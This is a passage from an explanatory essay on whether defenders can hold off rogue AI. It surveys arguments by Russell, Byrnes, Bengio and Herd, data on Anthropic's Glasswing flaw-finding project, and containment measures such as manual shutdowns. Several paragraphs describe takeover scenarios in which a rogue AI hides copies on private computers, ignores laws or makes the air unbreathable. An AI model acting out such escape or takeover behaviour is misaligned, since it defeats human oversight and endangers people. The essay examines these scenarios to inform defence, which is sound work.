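Russell agrees that people should use the tools they have, with as little harm to personal freedom as possible. But he finds humans huddling in bunkers while superintelligences fight "hardly reassuring", even if some of the machines are on our side. He would much rather stop malicious AI before it becomes powerful. His reply shows that bystanders could suffer terribly even if the defenders won, but not that the defenders would lose. It is a much stronger objection to a war between superintelligences than to the AI that flagged the break-in at Hugging Face.

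Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more detailed case in 2022. He was pessimistic about defending the world against out-of-control AI that somebody else had built, even if the defenders had equally capable AI that did what they wanted. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them, as when one person releases a virus and everybody else needs a vaccine. Defenders also have to obey laws, win public support and coordinate with one another. A company that suspected copies were hiding on a million private computers could not lawfully break into all of them, but a rogue AI could ignore the law. And people might not trust even a well-behaved AI enough to let it act quickly.

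Humans also have bodies to protect. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* gives the crude example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would need sealed shelters, while the AI would need no equivalent defence. This advantage matters only if the AI can do without people. If it still relied on human engineers to keep its power stations running, an attack that killed them would also cut off its own power.

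Bengio accepts that the world may need defensive AI but worries about who would control it. In the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023, he proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries, under international oversight, to develop defences against rogue AI. If one laboratory lost control of its system, or a government seized it, the others could respond. He would keep some of the work secret so that attackers couldn't study it. This seems safer than trusting one country, but every extra laboratory is another place from which someone could steal a dangerous model. Secrecy would also make the work harder for the public to oversee.

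In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd hopes that the first people with an obedient AI of at least human-level ability would declare a worldwide moratorium and use the AI to enforce it before dangerous systems spread. This more forceful approach would avoid Russell's battle by keeping the other side from getting such systems, but it would also give a few people the exclusive power that a coup requires.

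### Finding flaws and fixing them

Attackers seem to have an advantage because they need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to find them all. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the defenders have a 99.9% chance of fixing each one, they have only a 37% chance of fixing them all.

Layers of defence can reverse this. An attacker who must get past five independent barriers, with an even chance at each, succeeds about 3% of the time. Sometimes a discovery also favours defenders on a large scale. A commenter on *The offense defense balance rarely changes* gives the example of public-key encryption, which was widely assumed to be impossible until its invention in the 1970s and now makes online shopping safe enough to be practical.

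AI has recently given defenders a head start in finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws and write attacks that exploit them. The project was meant to let these organisations secure their software before attackers had anything comparable. By late May the model had flagged 23,019 issues in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Reviewers checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical and confirmed more than 90%.

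Repairs have been much slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a November review of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company. Of the 5,276 flaws he counted, 217 (about 4%) were marked fixed, 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers but not marked fixed, and 193 had not yet been reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

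The ledger probably understates how quickly defenders fix flaws. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* notes that not every fix gets a public notice. The ledger also omits repairs that Anthropic's partners make to their own products, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*. There could be many of these repairs, since Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* says that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

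Many of the reported flaws may also be harmless. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing and examined 34. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

False alarms still burden defenders more than attackers. An attacker's AI can try a hundred doubtful flaws and discard those that don't work, while a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to read each report in case it is serious. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. For now, AI seems to have given defenders a clear advantage in finding flaws, but they will lose much of that advantage if they can't repair the flaws faster.

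### Using the lead

Defenders have time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers get a comparable model. In IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026), Ed Skoudis, who runs a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, calls this a chance to "drain the swamp of vulnerabilities." Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, so defenders have a real but short head start.

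Suppose the lead is 120 days and the maintainers take the customary 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details. Users then have 30 days to install the update before criminals can download a model that can find the flaw unaided. Users may have less time, because attackers can study the fix, as they could with the Firefox fixes.

Thirty days would not have been enough for many hospitals to patch their systems against the WannaCry worm in 2017. The National Audit Office reports that the NHS's technology agency sent critical alerts in March and April telling organizations to install the patch. Every NHS organization infected on or after 12 May was still running unpatched or unsupported Windows. The agency had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. The head start therefore helps most with software that its maker can update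 directly, and least with old machines that their owners don't want to switch off.

A list of unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, told IT Brew that his first reaction to Glasswing was "Wow, that's a big target." A thief who obtained the list could exploit the flaws without waiting for a better model.

Some preparations don't depend on finding each flaw first. The NHS organizations could have kept WannaCry out by managing their firewalls properly, even without the patch. Gruetzemacher suggests power stations with manual shutdowns that software can't override, and robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorization. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain their systems and that governments coordinate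 across borders. Rehearsing those plans would settle who is in charge, which the NHS had to work out during the attack.

These measures, like the defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would help whether or not a criminal's AI still obeyed him. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that if such measures could stop even a superintelligence, open models would no longer threaten human survival, whereas solving alignment alone would not remove that threat.
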